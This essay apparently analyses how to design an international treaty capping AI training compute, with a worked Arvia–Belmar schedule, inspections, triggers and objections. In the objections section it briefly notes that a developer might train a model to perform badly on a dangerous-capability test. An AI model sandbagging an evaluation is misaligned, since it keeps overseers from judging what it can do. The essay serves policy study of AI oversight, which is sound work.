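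The next choice is whether later duties start on a fixed date or on a trigger, such as a test showing that an AI system has a dangerous ability. A date may come too late if AI improves faster than expected, and a trigger may never operate because tests can miss a dangerous ability. Barnett warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Starting the duties at whichever comes first limits both risks, since the date sets the longest possible wait and the trigger can only shorten it.

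A standstill also needs a baseline that nobody can raise, such as the largest training run that any party had finished before talks became public. If the cap counts a run's total operations, runs in progress need no exemption. Under a cap of 10²⁷ operations, a company that had used 8 × 10²⁶ of a planned 3 × 10²⁷ could continue until it reached the cap and keep the resulting model. Companies could keep offering older models to customers but could not train them beyond the cap. Applying the cap to older models avoids the problem in the EU's AI Act, under which a system launched just before the deadline can escape the rules indefinitely.

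Negotiators then have to decide who may tighten the rules. In the draft treaty, a technical body can revise definitions and thresholds, but an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China can veto the changes and must agree unanimously on amendments. This protects the limits from being loosened hastily, but also lets either country block stricter ones. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *Part III* of a report on tamper-proof chip controls that when every major state has to approve a rule, the state most willing to take risks decides how strict it will be. One answer is to let either party tighten a limit briefly on its own, but require both to agree before loosening it.

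What happens by default matters most when the parties disagree. Finke's treaty would end unless the parties agreed to conditions or an extension, so a government that wanted to race could end it by refusing. Aarne and Petrie's chips would run under rules that expire after, say, three months, and would lock if nobody approved new rules. One state could then threaten to shut down every data centre by withholding its approval, so Aarne and Petrie would allow some of the approving states to extend the old rules. A later version might instead fall back to basic rules that permit ordinary use of AI but not research on more powerful systems.

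Exit terms must address two dangers that call for different notice periods. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large groups of chips. A long notice period protects the other parties from a sudden race, though a departing state might ignore this duty and leave anyway. Finke recommends four months because a state outside the treaty might start building a data centre large enough to match the leaders, and the fastest such project so far took about that long. A treaty can include both periods if the shorter one applies only when there is evidence that an outside state is building such a data centre.

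### An illustrative schedule

Suppose Arvia leads the world in AI and Belmar is six months behind. Their talks become public on 1 January 2028. The first cap is the size of the largest training run that either had finished by the previous day, which in this example is 10²⁷ operations.

| Date | Duty | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2028 (signature) | No training run may exceed 10²⁷ operations. The parties list their large runs in progress and put no more chips in undeclared sites. | Sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence |
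| 1 December 2028 | The parties register every site with more computing power than 1,000 H100s and admit inspectors. | Inspectors count chips and install cameras. |
| 1 June 2029, or 30 days after a trigger | The cap falls to 3.3 × 10²⁶. | Inspectors compare each site's records with its power use. |
| 1 December 2029 | The parties meet to set later caps and the conditions for raising them. | None |
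| 1 June 2030 | The cap falls to 1.1 × 10²⁶, and by two thirds again each June, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Sites must pass tests of what their chips are doing or switch them off. | Inspectors compare chip activity with known patterns and film idle chips. |

The cap falls by two thirds a year to offset a threefold yearly improvement in training methods, the lowest estimate Barnett cites. If the highest estimate is right, the most capable model within the cap would still improve as though computing had grown 20-fold a year, so the schedule would slow progress but not stop it.

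The parties agree in advance on a test of whether a model can do most of the work of an AI research team without help. If either party declares that a model has passed, the next cap applies to both for 90 days. It continues after that only if a panel of experts, including some from other countries, confirms the result. A party can leave with 12 months' notice, or four months' if an outsider is about to exceed the cap. The departing party's duties continue until the notice ends.

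The registration threshold leaves some room to cheat. A thousand H100s running for a year at 40 per cent of their top speed perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a ninth of the 2030 cap, so a government would have to link nine or more hidden sites of that size to break the cap within a year. Advances in training across distant sites are making this easier. Later cuts to the cap would reduce the number of sites needed, so the threshold would have to fall along with the cap.

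### Three ways it could go wrong

A company in Arvia might rush to train a larger model before signature. If its data centres perform 10²⁵ operations a day, a run that starts when the talks become public reaches about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations by 1 June. The baseline prevents the company from raising the cap, and the agreement can forbid the company to use the model. But the model would still exist, and Belmar could not be sure that every copy was gone. The schedule fails this test unless the wait is shorter. If the governments signed after one month, the run would have reached only 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Better still, they could announce a temporary cap on the day they announce the talks. They would have few ways to check compliance at first, but a run of that size occupies very large data centres for months, and many employees would notice.

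Suppose verification is also late, and inspectors cannot test what chips are doing until 2032 instead of 2030. The duty to switch off unchecked chips would still apply in June 2030, and cameras can confirm that a chip is unplugged. Owners would lose their income from running existing AI systems, which would encourage both governments to finish the tests, though it would put less pressure on whichever earned less from AI. A milder fallback would cut the data links between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little for large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart think this would need inspectors on site and only small changes to existing equipment. It would be a better first resort, with switching off reserved for sites that refused the restriction.

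Letting the date slip with no fallback would be dangerous. In Gan's model, deterring the follower from cheating takes 0.032 discoveries a month at the start of the pause and 0.067 after two years, which is more than either country would pay for. Gan's dates do not apply exactly to the schedule, which permits some training, but under both the schedule and Gan's pause, the number of chips grows and cheating becomes quicker over time.

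Finally, the round in December 2029 might fail because Arvia wants a higher cap and Belmar refuses. Under the default, the cap falls the following June, so Arvia cannot win by stalling. But Belmar can now block an increase even if researchers have shown that larger models are safe. Arvia could then give notice and leave. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race before the cost of monitoring, so a default that left Arvia worse off by more than this would make leaving attractive. The automatic cuts therefore have to be strict enough to bring both sides back to negotiations but not so strict that one prefers to race. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing at signature on some of the evidence that would justify a higher cap, instead of leaving all of it to the second round.

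### Objections

Governments that are behind may object that a standstill favours the leader. This schedule leaves Belmar some room to catch up. If its largest training run took 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the first cap allows it a run 2.5 times as large while Arvia stands still. After the cap falls to 3.3 × 10²⁶, Belmar can still match the models Arvia had at the start if its training methods are by then three times as efficient as those Arvia used. The objection is stronger if Arvia can keep its best methods secret. The leader's own objection is that it would lose its advantage, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. They suggest that access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could attract other countries. Arvia could offer Belmar the use of its existing systems, though Belmar might not want to depend on a rival that could withdraw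 them.

Triggers can fail in ways that a panel of experts cannot correct. If a test misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and four appear in a year, the chance that it misses at least one is 59 per cent, assuming independent errors. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the test. The fixed date limits how long such a mistake can delay the next cap, but the model will already exist. False alarms are less serious, because they last only 90 days unless the panel confirms them. However, Belmar could declare one just to interrupt an important run in Arvia, so the agreement might need to limit how often a party can declare an alarm.

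Early duties could also discourage governments from joining. Listing training runs takes little effort, and the first cap prevents only growth beyond what anyone has already done. Governments are more likely to resist inspections, because the openness that reassures a rival can also expose military secrets. One compromise would let each party keep up to 5,000 H100s, or their equivalent, in military sites closed to inspectors. At 40 per cent of their top speed, these chips would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, a little over half the 2030 cap. The exemption would have to shrink in later years, and each government would still have to trust the other's count. If neither could accept even this, both might still sign a treaty without inspections, but Gan's model suggests that each would then have reason to cheat.

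The remaining objection is that limits may sacrifice benefits for nothing. Estimates of what a pause would achieve depend heavily on assumptions. In Gan's model, a 12-month joint pause with continued safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent. But Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from the leader's unrestricted development, a figure from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The estimated risk after a 24-month pause is 7 per cent if the first country to develop the most advanced AI can end the danger from both programmes, and 79 per cent if it cannot.

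The case for the limits is strongest if a dangerous model would cause irreversible harm and researchers can use the delay to learn how to prevent it. A government that doubts either point has reason to prefer the registers and inspections alone, which would still let it impose a cap later. If the limits prove to be a mistake, the schedule reduces the harm by keeping existing systems in use and letting the parties raise the cap whenever they agree. Some harm could still remain. For example, if a larger model would have helped doctors find a treatment two years sooner, patients whom the treatment could have saved would die during the delay.
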